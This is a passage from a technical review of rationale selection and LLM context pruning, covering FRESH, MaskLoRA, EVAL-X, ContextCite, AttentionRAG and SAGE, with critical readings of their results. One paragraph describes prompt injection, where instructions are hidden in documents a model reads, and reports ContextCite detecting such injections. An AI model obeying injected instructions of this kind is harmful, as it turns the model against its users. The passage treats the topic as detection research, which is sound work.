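| SST (20%) | 90 | 74 | 59 | 68 | 81 |
| AG News (20%) | 94 | 92 | 72 | 86 | 91 |
| Evidence Inference (10%) | 73 | 47 | 50 | 62 | 66 |
| Movie reviews (30%) | 95 | 87 | – | 93 | 94 |
| MultiRC (20%) | 68 | 64 | 44 | 66 | 63 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH performs nearly as well as the full-text model. That is fair for movie reviews and MultiRC, but on SST even the better of the two scoring methods loses nine points. SST sentences average 17 words, so a 20% budget leaves only three or four.

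Part of FRESH's advantage over joint training is reliability. On SST, the REINFORCE model's scores ranged from 47 to 84 across random seeds, and its best run beat FRESH's best of 82. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the joint models. They tended to keep all of the text or none of it, so the experimenters cut their rationales to the budget at test time, and the predictors may have received less text than they were trained on.

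These results include no classifier trained on randomly chosen tokens, so they don't show how much the attribution scores contributed. The movie reviews average 728 words, so a 30% selection keeps about 218, and a classifier might well be able to judge the sentiment from that many words however they were chosen. An experiment that used people instead of a classifier did include a random baseline. Given scattered words from 100 movie reviews, people classified 87% correctly with FRESH's selection and 65% with a random one. With unbroken spans, the gap was smaller, at 92% versus 84%.

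On MultiRC, people reached 69% accuracy with FRESH's spans, 65% with random spans and 87% with the evidence that human annotators had marked. FRESH's rationales therefore often lacked the evidence people needed. The trained classifier lost almost no accuracy on the same dataset, probably because the full-text model was not very accurate to begin with.

More recent joint models still lose accuracy. Brinner and Zarrieß tested four of them on abstracts from invasion biology. The four had F1 scores between 61.8 and 75.3, compared with 77.6 for a standard classifier. Scores on that dataset vary between training runs, so the smallest of these losses may be due to chance. On movie reviews, the four scored between 93.0 and 95.5, compared with 96.5 for the standard classifier.

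### Results on unfamiliar domains

A selector trained on film reviews may fail to pick out the words that matter in a restaurant review. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained models on one dataset and tested them on others without retraining. They used three sets of mostly film and restaurant reviews (SST, IMDb and Yelp) and three categories of Amazon product reviews, which gave 12 pairs in which the training and test sets differed.

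The table shows macro F1 for the first group. FRESH kept 20% of the tokens on SST, 2% on IMDb and 10% on Yelp. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, and DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a neutral input. HardKuma used an LSTM, an older recurrent network, so it has its own full-text baseline.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, full text | FRESH, scaled attention | FRESH, DeepLift | FRESH, integrated gradients | LSTM, full text | HardKuma |
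|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 90.1 | 87.7 | 84.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 77.6 |
| SST | IMDb | 84.3 | 81.8 | 64.0 | 56.3 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| SST | Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 91.1 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 59.7 | 87.4 | 82.0 |
| IMDb | SST | 85.8 | 80.9 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 77.5 | 73.6 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 | 79.4 | 69.1 | 41.0 | 47.2 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.9 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 71.9 | 96.0 | 92.4 |
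| Yelp | SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 88.6 | 78.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 | 84.5 | 73.3 |

Scaled attention keeps most of the accuracy on IMDb with only one token in fifty, while integrated gradients, which selected useful pixels well in photographs, does badly. A method that works on the dataset the model was trained on may not work on another. On IMDb, DeepLift almost matches scaled attention when the model is trained on IMDb, but is 18 points behind when the model is trained on SST. Scaled attention also fails when a model trained on Yelp is applied to SST.

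A possible reason is that the selector prefers words that were common in its own training data, since the predictor can't recover anything the selector drops. In the product review "Work great and sound good", models trained on music products put the most weight on "sound good", but a model trained on groceries put it on "Work great".

Chrysostomou and Aletras are too generous in describing the out-of-domain performance as comparable to that of full-text models. They base this on the lack of a significant difference in 9 of 12 pairs for HardKuma and 5 of 12 for FRESH with its two best scoring methods. But HardKuma was at least 3.9 points worse than its baseline in four pairs, and only three of its differences were significant, so at least one gap of that size counted as no difference. When trained on IMDb and tested on Yelp, HardKuma beat its baseline, but both scored below 50, roughly what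 random guessing would score with two equally common classes.

The sufficiency of the scores on a frozen model was rarely significantly correlated with how well FRESH did with them. The correlation ranged from −0.67 to 0.97 across combinations of training and test data. Each correlation compares only five scoring methods, though, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. Being able to predict FRESH's performance from sufficiency would save a lot of computation.

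### A bound on the effect of dropped tokens

*MaskLoRA* (Rafiuddin, 2026) uses one model as both selector and predictor. It builds on LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's original weights and adds a small set of trainable ones, called an adapter. A token's score is how far the adapter moves the model's internal representation of that token, averaged over the layers. The model learns to answer correctly from masked text and to give the same prediction as it does on the full text.

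The paper includes a theorem that seems to justify dropping the lowest-scoring tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \le C \sum_{i\ \text{dropped}} \hat{s}_i$$

Here p and q are the model's predicted probabilities on the full and the masked text, KL measures how far apart they are, ŝᵢ is the score of token i, and C is a constant. If the scores of the dropped tokens add up to a small total, the prediction can't have changed much.

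The proof first shows that the divergence is at most twice the largest change in any of the model's raw outputs. That change is at most the sum of the effects of erasing each dropped token. The proof then assumes that each of these effects is no larger than a constant times the token's score. This assumes that the scores limit a token's influence, which is what one would want a proof to establish.

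The assumption can't hold in general. If an adapter changes nothing, every score is zero, and the bound would imply that deleting the whole text leaves the prediction unchanged. For trained adapters, Rafiuddin reports a correlation of 0.68 between the scores and the sensitivity of the outputs in the middle layers. This is encouraging, but the bound requires the assumption to hold for every token, and a correlation of that size allows many exceptions.

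Even when the bound holds, keeping the top-scoring tokens minimises only the bound, so another selection might change the prediction less. Suppose C is 10 and the text is "not dull", with scores of 0.2 for "not" and 0.3 for "dull". Dropping "not" changes the prediction by 1.5, within its bound of 2, and dropping "dull" changes it by 0.1, within its bound of 3. A filter that can keep one word will keep "dull", the higher-scoring word, and cause the larger change.

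The measured losses are small on short texts and proportionally larger on long ones. The task in NarrativeQA is to answer questions about long stories, and the task in GovReport is to summarize government reports.

| Share of tokens kept | Average of five short-text tests | NarrativeQA, exact match | NarrativeQA, F1 | GovReport, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.4 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 34.8 |
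| about 70% | 88.2 | 44.4 | 56.9 | 34.6 |
| about 50% | 87.7 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 34.0 |
| about 30% | 86.8 | 42.7 | 54.8 | 33.1 |

With 30% of the tokens, the model loses 1.8% of its score on the short tests and 4.5% of its exact matches on NarrativeQA. In the paper's text, the exact-match losses are up to 0.6 points with half the tokens and about 1.1 with 30%, but in its table they are 0.8 and 2.0. Rafiuddin also warns that the filter may remove weak early clues that the model needs for a later step of reasoning, which an average score can hide.

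*MaskLoRA* reports a sufficiency of 99.2% with half the tokens. Sufficiency here is performance on the kept tokens divided by performance on the full text, so 99.2% is the drop from 88.4 to 87.7 written as a ratio. Filtering by plain attention reaches 98.5%. Removing the kept tokens separates the two methods better, overturning 59.3% of *MaskLoRA*'s predictions and 42.3% of those made with attention.

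### What the construction guarantees

The claim that select-then-predict models are faithful by construction is true of the predictor. If the rationale is "superb acting", the predictor received only those two words. But the complete model includes the selector, which processed the whole text, and the rationale doesn't explain why the selector chose those words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they don't clearly understand how the predictor uses the rationale either.

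This gap matters because one of their reasons for wanting faithful explanations is to find out whether a model exploits sensitive information such as gender. Suppose a hiring model's rationales never contain a name or a pronoun. The selector may still have read the pronouns and picked out weaknesses for women and strengths for men. The decisions would then depend on gender, although no rationale would show it.

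*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) compares the rationale to the last internal representation in an image classifier. The classifier's decision uses only that representation, but few people would accept it as an explanation, because the network that produced it is opaque. A rationale seems different mainly because people can read it.

They also tested how stable the selections are by replacing single words in SST sentences with near-synonyms, looking only at cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5% of these cases for a HardKuma-type model and 22.6% for one trained with REINFORCE. In the HardKuma-type model, about 70% of the changed selections were at words other than the edited one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and edited sentences. They got 45 of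 80 pairs right, close to the 40 expected from guessing.

Unstable selections make it hard for a user to work out why the selector chose particular words. They don't prove that the rationales are unfaithful, since a selector might switch between two equally good pieces of evidence.

### A selector that gives away the answer

In the worst case, the selector determines the label and encodes it in the rationale. In a made-up set of 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, every review contains both "the" and "a". A selector that recognises sentiment perfectly could reduce each positive review to a single "the" and each negative one to a single "a".

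The predictor soon learns that "the" means positive and "a" means negative, and it reaches 100% accuracy. It does this with complete confidence, on a budget of one word, using nothing outside the rationale. The model is excellent by all these standards, even though neither word describes a film. The accuracy measures how well the selector classifies, so if the selector misjudged 80 reviews, accuracy would fall to 92% even though the predictor would still be applying its rule perfectly.

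This is label leakage, and readers would notice it immediately here. Zheng and colleagues describe a version that is much harder to detect. A hidden classifier reads the whole review, and the selector keeps the three most positive words if the verdict is positive and the three most negative words if it is negative. For a mixed review, the rationale might be "charming, funny, warm" or "slow, dull, weak", and either would look like sensible evidence even though it doesn't explain how the classifier reached its verdict.

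FRESH has the same sequence of parts: a classifier that reads the full text, a selection based on that classifier, and a second classifier. Scaled attention uses the gradients of the class the first model predicted, so the selection can depend on the prediction. This doesn't show that FRESH leaks in practice. But when 2% of a review is enough for an F1 of 87.9, some of that score could come from which words were selected, and the score alone can't separate this from the contribution of their meaning.

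One proposed remedy adds a third model, which is trained to predict the label from the words the selector dropped. The selector is trained to make this model fail, so it must keep all the useful evidence. Zheng and colleagues point out that it can do that and still include a signal such as "the" or "a". The predictor may then rely on the signal, while the rest of the rationale makes the model look reasonable.

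### A formal condition

Let S be the positions that the selector keeps in a text, x_S the words in those positions, and y the label. Label leakage occurs when

$$P(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S) \ne P(y \mid x_S)$$

The right side is the share of texts with label y among all texts that have these words in these positions. The left side is the same share among only the texts where the selector chose exactly these positions. If the two are always equal, the selector's choice gives no information about the label beyond the words and their positions. In the film example, "the" is equally common in both classes, so the right side is 0.5 for a positive label, but the left side is 1.

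Leakage can also arise without an arbitrary code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) reports that existing selectors can encode predictions in their selections and can miss control-flow features, which determine which other features matter. Suppose a form has a switch and two boxes, A and B. The switch indicates which box holds the customer's verdict, "good" or "bad", and the other box is filled with one of those words at random. The switch points to each box half the time, and both verdicts are equally common.

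If the selector keeps only the correct box, the predictor can score 100% by repeating the word in it. But on its own, the word "good" in box A makes a good verdict only 75% likely, because A is the correct box half the time and, when it isn't, its word still matches the verdict half the time by chance. The predictor scores higher than 75% because the selector uses the switch to choose the box, then leaves the switch out of the rationale.

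### Judging selections with EVAL-X

EVAL-X, which *Have We Learned to Explain?* introduced, evaluates a selection with a predictor that had no chance to learn the selector's code. The experimenter trains this predictor, q, on random subsets of each input:

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\log q(y \mid x_S)\big]$$

Here the experimenter draws S at random, without regard to the text or its label, so the choice of positions carries no information about y. The best possible q then gives the probability on the right side of the leakage condition. Next, the experimenter runs q on the selector's rationales. For the selector that keeps "the" or "a", q assigns 0.5 to each label, and accuracy falls from 100% to chance.

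The same paper proposes REAL-X, which trains the selector against a predictor of this kind. On images, REAL-X scored better on EVAL-X than other jointly trained methods, which is expected because it was designed to mirror that evaluation. It also found control-flow features in synthetic data, which is more convincing evidence because the experimenters knew which features mattered.

EVAL-X doesn't detect every leak, and accuracy is the wrong measure to use with it. In the form example, when the input to q is "good" in box A, q assigns a probability of 0.75 to a good verdict. Its most likely answer is "good", which is always right for this selector, so accuracy is 100%. Only the probability indicates that the rationale is missing the switch, because it would be 1 if the switch were included.

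Even scoring by probability can rank selectors wrongly. With the leaking selector, q always gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.75, for an average log-probability of −0.29. With a non-leaking selector that always keeps box A, q gives the correct verdict 0.75 in three quarters of cases and 0.25 in the rest, for an average of −0.56. With a budget of one box, EVAL-X therefore scores the leaking selector higher.

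A sentence of 17 words has 131,072 possible subsets, and no real predictor learns the right probability for all of them. If training keeps each token with a probability of one half, it will almost never cut a 200-word review to a four-word rationale, so the shortest rationales get the least reliable scores. Varying the share of kept tokens during training would help. Like retraining, EVAL-X in this form doesn't show what an existing classifier relied on.

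### Letting the classifier read everything

Another way to keep a selector from determining the answer is to train the classifier on the full text and use the rationale to explain its decision afterwards. Brinner and Zarrieß do this with a single model that outputs both a prediction and a mask. Training adjusts the mask so that the model can recognise the correct class from the kept words but not from the rest, without training the classifier on the masked texts. The model's F1 was 77.7 on the biology abstracts and 97.5 on movie reviews, about the same as the standard classifier's.

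The model no longer predicts the label from the rationale, so leakage can't raise its accuracy. But this also removes the guarantee that the classifier used only the rationale, so the experimenter again has to test the rationale by deletion, on masked text that the classifier wasn't trained on. In those tests, the new model had the best comprehensiveness on both datasets, but several older attribution methods had better sufficiency on the biology abstracts.

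Rationales can also guide training without filtering the text. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four small language models to attend to words that people had marked, then tested them on complete texts. Average performance improved in 6 to 8 of 14 tasks, depending on the model. BERT gained most clearly in detecting arguments about unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

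Kamp and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how sufficient a dataset's rationales were and how much they helped in training. For BERT, the correlation between a dataset's average sufficiency score and the gain from training was −0.49. The negative sign is what we would expect if more sufficient rationales help more, but the correlation was not significant with only six datasets. In individual texts, a large drop in probability when the model was given only the rationale tended to go with a correct prediction on the full text. They take this as a sign that the score mainly reflects the effect of the surrounding words. But part of the pattern arises because they measure the probability of the correct label, which can fall by up to 0.95 if it is 0.95 on the full text, but by at most 0.2 if it is 0.2, when the model's prediction is probably wrong.

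## Pruning the context of large language models

People often give a language model more text than it needs. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, a search system fetches documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt as context. Much of this context is usually irrelevant. Context pruning removes the irrelevant part before the model answers, which saves computation and can make the answers more accurate.

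Some pruners choose what to keep using context attribution, which scores the passages, sentences or tokens of a supplied context by their influence on a generated answer. Because the answering model is frozen, distribution shift is a concern, but less of one here because these pruners mostly keep whole sentences or passages, which look much more like ordinary input than scattered words do.

### How ContextCite scores sentences

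Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, adapted the linear surrogate behind LIME to generated answers. Their method has four steps:

1. **The model answers** the question from the full context.
2. **The program deletes sentences at random**, each with a probability of one half, and calculates how likely the model would be to give the same answer from what is left. It repeats this between 32 and 256 times.
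3. **It converts each probability** p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a logit can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
4. **It fits a linear model**, as LIME does, to predict the logit from which sentences were present. The weights are the attribution scores.

In symbols:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not, wᵢ is the sentence's score, and b is a constant. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. LASSO works well here because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it also keeps the number of deletions low. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

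The linear model can fail when a context repeats information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that if many sentences contain the same information, the answer changes only when all of them are missing. With five such sentences, random deletion removes all five in only one of 32 attempts on average. Each of the five may therefore get a low score, and a filter could discard the fact.

### Answering again from the top sentences

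The pruning experiment used Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Each HotpotQA question comes with several short documents. The answer requires combining facts from some of them, and the others only seem relevant. Natural Questions pairs Google searches with Wikipedia articles. The model first answered each question from the full context. ContextCite then scored each sentence in the context using 256 runs of the model, and the model answered again from only the k highest-scoring sentences.

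| Dataset | Average number of sentences | Values of k | What the filter kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42 | 2 to 16 | Every document containing a top-k sentence |
| Natural Questions | 103 | 8 to 128 | The top-k sentences only |

On both datasets, pruning raised the average F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. The paper plots F1 for each k but does not list the values, so readers can only estimate the gains from the chart.

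The budgets are also less strict than the values of k suggest. On HotpotQA, a k of 2 can keep two whole documents. On Natural Questions, the average article has fewer than 128 sentences, so a k of 128 removes nothing from many articles.

A larger problem is that the experiment compares the pruned context only with the full one, not with random sentences, the first k sentences of the article, or the sentences most similar to the question. The opening sentences alone might have helped on Natural Questions, as they did with news articles. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the attribution scores.

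The attribution scores come from a linear model fitted to contexts with about half the sentences randomly deleted. For a 103-sentence article, this almost never leaves as few as eight sentences, so a filter that keeps only eight relies on the model in a range where it had no data.

Separate deletion tests give better evidence that the scores reflect influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the one, three or five top-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the original statement fell. ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, leave-one-out and semantic similarity, even when it used only 32 deletions. Its scores also predicted the effects of new random deletions well. Like LIME, ContextCite may have an advantage in deletion tests, but these tests do measure how sentences influence the original answer, which accuracy does not.

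### One weight per attention head

Running a model 256 extra times for every question is expensive. AT2, the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that uses deletions to learn how much to rely on each attention head, does most of the work once, in advance. It scores each part of the context by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

Here aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to part s of the context while the model writes its answer, and θₕ is a learned weight for that head. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the weights from 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. Training adjusts the weights so that, across deletions, the summed scores of the remaining parts correlate as closely as possible with the logit of the original answer. The same weights then work for new questions, and scoring an answer takes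 less than half the time of one run of the model.

They tested pruning on 4,000 HotpotQA questions, this time keeping or removing whole passages. They compared pruning by AT2 scores with four alternatives: no pruning, pruning by average attention, pruning by a ContextCite-style surrogate based on 32 deletions, and keeping only the two passages that the dataset marks as containing the evidence. AT2 improved F1 over the full context, and by more than average attention or the surrogate did. The paper again gives the values only in a chart. AT2 may have had a small advantage because it was trained on other HotpotQA questions, although in the deletion tests a version trained on general instructions did about as well.

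The model did substantially better with only the two marked passages than with the full context, and these passages served as the benchmark for an ideal filter. But they come from the dataset's labels and would be the same for any model, so the benchmark contains no information about what the model relied on.

### Why deleting text can improve an answer

Cohen-Wang and colleagues give two reasons why a model might answer wrongly from a long context. It may use the wrong sentences, or it may misinterpret the right ones because the rest of the text is distracting. They argue that pruning the context with ContextCite can fix the second kind of error but not the first.

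A made-up passage illustrates both:

*The Hollin Bridge opened in 1931. Floods closed it in 1974. The council reopened it in 1979. The Hollin footbridge reopened in 1983. A café opened beside the river in 1990.*

Suppose the question is how many years the bridge was closed, and the model answers "six". It used the right two dates, 1974 and 1979, but the other dates caused it to get the difference wrong. The sentences about 1974 and 1979 get the highest scores, because without either one the model would have been unlikely to answer "six". A filter that keeps two sentences keeps these, and the model now answers "five", which is correct.

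As with the two film reviews that filtering corrected, this gain in accuracy shows that the explanation failed. The removed sentences had low scores, yet they must have influenced the first answer. Perhaps each had such a small effect that LASSO set its score to zero, but together they were enough to cause the mistake.

### When the scores explain a wrong answer

Now suppose the model is asked when the Hollin Bridge reopened and answers "1983" because it confuses the bridge with the footbridge. ContextCite scores the sentences by their effect on the probability of "1983", and the constant b is −3.

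| Sentence | Score for the answer "1983" |
|---|---|
| The Hollin Bridge opened in 1931. | 0 |
| Floods closed it in 1974. | 0 |
| The council reopened it in 1979. | −2 |
| The Hollin footbridge reopened in 1983. | 5 |
| A café opened beside the river in 1990. | 0 |

With all five sentences, the logit is −3 − 2 + 5 = 0, so the model gives "1983" a probability of 0.50. The sentence with the correct date has a negative score because it makes "1983", the wrong answer, less likely. It ranks last, so a filter that keeps one to four sentences removes it. Removing it raises the logit to 2 and the probability of "1983" to 0.88.

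The scores are entirely faithful here. They identify the sentence that led the model to the wrong answer, and the sufficiency score of −0.38 is excellent. But the filter removed the only sentence that could have corrected that answer and made the model more confident in it.

This circularity matters because pruning can raise accuracy only on questions that the model first answered wrongly, which are where answer-based scores are the least reliable guide to the evidence. The scores can also mislead when the model overlooks the evidence. The prompt in the ContextCite experiment included an instruction to say so if the context didn't contain the answer. If the model wrongly said this, the scores would explain the refusal, and the overlooked sentence would probably score near or below zero.

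Prompt injection is a more serious example. An attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model will read. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find such instructions, and in most cases the malicious instruction had the highest score of any sentence. Their main text gives a success rate above 95%, but the appendix lists 90% and 85% for two kinds of attack on a small model, Phi-3-mini, and about 99% for attacks on Llama-3-8B. The Phi-3-mini figures come from only about 20 cases each. The scores are very useful for detecting an attack, but a filter that keeps the highest-scoring sentences would keep the attack as well.

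Attribution scores can help with wrong answers if they are used to check the answer instead of filtering the input. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B checked whether the top-scoring sentences supported its answer. This distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones substantially better than checking against the full context. In the bridge example, a sentence about a footbridge does not support a claim about the bridge, so this check could expose the mistake that the filter would preserve.

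Attention-based scores may be less vulnerable to circularity. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that attention contributes to the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the one the model writes. A model that gives similar probabilities to 1979 and 1983 may attend to the evidence for both. Attention therefore explains the answer "1983" less precisely, but it may be a better filter because it may keep the evidence for the correct date.

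### Pruning by attention in RAG systems

*ATTENTIONRAG* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses attention, but reduces the answer to a single token. For a question such as "Where is Daniel?", a language model first writes the beginning of an answer, "Daniel is in the". A scoring model then reads the context in chunks and predicts the next word for each chunk. If that word is "none", the method drops the whole chunk. Otherwise, it adds up the attention from that word to each token of the chunk, picks the tokens with the most attention, and keeps the sentences that contain them.

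The table shows results when Llama 3.1 8B gives the final answer. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one, followed by how many times shorter the context became. 2WikiMQA, like HotpotQA, requires facts from several documents. TriviaQA mainly tests fact retrieval, and BABILong embeds the facts needed for simple reasoning in longer texts.

| Dataset | Full context | Random removal | AttentionRAG, 8B scorer | AttentionRAG, 70B scorer |
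|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMQA | 49 | 21 (5.0×) | 39 (6.3×) | 42 (15×) |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 5 (3.3×) | 45 (3.7×) | 48 (5.6×) |
| TriviaQA | 87 | 76 (1.7×) | 84 (2.0×) | 89 (1.7×) |
| BABILong, 1,000 tokens | 74 | 11 (2.9×) | 74 (3.8×) | – |
| BABILong, 2,000 tokens | 67 | 9 (3.3×) | 58 (3.8×) | – |
| BABILong, 4,000 tokens | 71 | 5 (3.3×) | 53 (5.6×) | – |

The HotpotQA result with the larger scorer is impressive, since accuracy fell by only two points when more than four fifths of the context was removed. But the paper's summary is too favourable in saying that the method compresses contexts by up to 6.3 times while maintaining or exceeding full-context performance. The 6.3 figure comes from 2WikiMQA, where accuracy fell by ten points. On BABILong, accuracy held up with 1,000 tokens but fell by 18 points with 4,000.

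The only gain in the table is two points on TriviaQA, and it depends on the settings. In a separate test, TriviaQA accuracy varied from 80% to 90% with the chunk size and the number of selected tokens. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the answering model, the same filter lowered TriviaQA accuracy from 94% to 88%.

The random baseline also makes AttentionRAG look better than it should. AttentionRAG keeps whole sentences, whereas random removal leaves broken words. One example in the paper begins "drada, of. th-century French Baron Er". Random removal's 5% accuracy on HotpotQA may therefore partly reflect unreadable text. Keeping random whole sentences would be a fairer control. Random removal does much less harm on TriviaQA, perhaps because it leaves more of the text there or because the model can answer many of the questions without the text.

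We can't learn much from these results about what the answering model relied on, because the scores often came from another model. The 70B scorer is a larger Llama model, and the scores for Qwen also came from Llama's attention. Filtering can preserve accuracy in these cases because different models need much of the same evidence, as happened when Javorský and colleagues filtered one model's input with another model's scores.

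A later method, *SAGE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses one model to score the text and another to write the answer. A small local model processes the document and the question, and SAGE adds up the attention from the words of the question to each token of the document. Headings and formatting attract attention whatever the question is, so SAGE repeats the calculation with a very different question about the same document and subtracts the result, after adjusting for the lengths of the questions. It then sends the highest-scoring stretches of text, up to the budget, to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which writes the answer.

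A wrong first answer can't determine what the filter keeps, because there is no first answer to explain. The small model can still attend to the wrong passage. In the bridge example, the word "reopened" could draw attention to the footbridge as well as to the bridge.

SAGE's results on QuALITY-hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages, depended on the size of the scoring model. When Gemini answered using 5% of the passage, its accuracy was 36% with a scorer of 1 billion parameters, 46% with one of 8 billion and 48% with one of 14 billion. With 10% of the passage, SAGE with the largest scorer was about as accurate as ordinary retrieval systems that used nearly four times as many tokens. This shows that SAGE selects text better than those systems do, but it doesn't show whether Gemini would have done better with the full passage.

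When SAGE kept 51% of the rows in tables from airlines' financial filings, accuracy was 87%, compared with 88% for the full tables. The test did not include a random selection of rows for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the questions needed careful selection.

SAGE also provides a clear example of distraction. For one question about a set of regulatory notices, the model had to give the state abbreviation and ZIP code of the company concerned. Accuracy was highest with small budgets and fell as the budget grew. A small budget was usually enough for the filter to keep the right ZIP code, and a larger one added sections containing other ZIP codes, which gave the answering model more wrong candidates.

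### Rankings compared with trial and error

A filter designed to improve accuracy doesn't need attribution scores. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, removed tokens from prompts by trial and error. Most of the prompts contained demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before the question. Their simplest method, a form of hill-climbing, goes through the prompt from left to right and tries removing each token. It keeps a removal if accuracy on 200 separate examples improves or drops only slightly, and it repeats these passes until no more removals are acceptable.

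The resulting prompts are often ungrammatical, but they can work better than the originals. One popular instruction for InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, is to work step by step to get the right answer. Shortening it to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" raised accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%. With Llama 3 8B, hill-climbing raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 68.0% to 77.1%.

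They also tested whether attribution scores could reduce the computation needed to find the right tokens to remove. Using GPT-2, they ranked the tokens of each prompt by gradients or attention, removed increasing shares of them, and used separate data to choose the best version. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, on movie-review sentiment (SST-2), on telling subjective from objective sentences (Subj), and on five-level ratings of Yelp reviews (Yelp-5).

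| How tokens were removed | SST-2 | Subj | Yelp-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 54.2 | 64.3 | 30.9 |
| Gradient norm | 66.5 | 72.3 | 33.6 |
| Gradient times input | 66.8 | 75.1 | 33.9 |
| Attention, first layer | 57.3 | 74.7 | 35.7 |
| Attention, average of all layers | 60.2 | 72.3 | 30.2 |
| Hill-climbing | 68.1 | 75.9 | 39.9 |

The paper's conclusion that attribution scores generally fail to guide pruning is too strong for these results. Hill-climbing was clearly better on Yelp-5, but on SST-2 it led the gradient methods by less than two points, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of more than ten points across prompts. On Subj, another gradient method, not included in the table, matched it. Most of the rankings improved on the original prompts. Their main weakness was that accuracy rose and fell irregularly as more tokens were removed, so the experimenters could find a good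 stopping point only by testing many versions.

Hill-climbing also has an advantage unrelated to faithfulness, because it uses the correct labels to decide which tokens to remove. An attribution score measures how much a token influences the output, but a strong influence can be harmful. Suppose a word in a demonstration often causes GPT-2 to choose the wrong label. A faithful gradient norm would give this word a high score, so the filter would keep it, while hill-climbing would remove it. So neither losing to hill-climbing nor improving accuracy shows whether a ranking is faithful.

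This experiment has limited relevance to pruning evidence from documents. It used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and pruned tokens from demonstrations rather than from text containing the answer. A demonstration can still show the model what kind of answer is wanted after losing most of its words, but a document may be useless without the relevant date.

### A pruner trained for relevance

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a model to make a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies the sources that support the statement. Pruning only requires finding text that supports a correct answer, not text that caused the model to make a particular statement.

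*PROVENCE* (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a pruner for RAG systems, a small model based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. To create its training data, the researchers collected questions and web passages, numbered each passage's sentences, and had Llama-3-8B answer from the passage while citing the sentences it used. Cited sentences counted as relevant and the others as irrelevant. If Llama marked the passage as containing no answer, every sentence counted as irrelevant. The researchers then trained PROVENCE to predict these labels from the question and the passage.

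PROVENCE processes the question and all the passage's sentences together, so it can take into account what a pronoun refers to. It selects sentences with a threshold rather than a fixed budget, so it can keep anything from no sentences to the whole passage. It can also rank the retrieved passages in the same step, so pruning adds almost no computation to a system that already ranks them.

Chirkova and colleagues report that pruning with PROVENCE causes little or no loss of accuracy across several subject areas, including Wikipedia, course syllabuses and biomedical literature. They don't claim that the selected sentences explain the answering model. PROVENCE doesn't use that model's answer, attention or gradients, so it selects the same sentences whichever model will answer.

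In the bridge example, a relevance pruner would ideally keep the sentence about the council reopening the bridge in 1979 and drop the one about the footbridge. The model would then answer correctly, but the kept sentence would not be the reason it had answered "1983" before. ContextCite would give the footbridge sentence a high score because it led to that answer, so pruning by ContextCite's scores would keep that sentence and the model would repeat its mistake.

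Even when the model's first answer is right, the text that pruning keeps may not be the text the model used, because the context can contain the same information more than once. A pruner that selects text by its relevance to the question can preserve accuracy just as well as ContextCite or AT2, so researchers need to test how deletions change the original answer to show that either method identifies what the model relied on.

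## Tests in which the true evidence is known

In a deletion test, the experimenter has to infer from the model's second answer whether the attribution scores were right. An experimenter who already knows which part of the input contains the evidence can check directly how the method scored that part. Measuring accuracy on the filtered input is then a separate test, and the two results can disagree. The model may fail even though the method found the right sentence, because a sentence on its own is unfamiliar input, or it may answer correctly from a second copy or from memory after the method missed the sentence.

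If researchers plant a feature in the data that every model needs in order to succeed, they know that a successful model relied on it. When people mark the evidence instead, their marks show what supports the correct answer, but the model may have used something else.

### Planting a feature that the model must use

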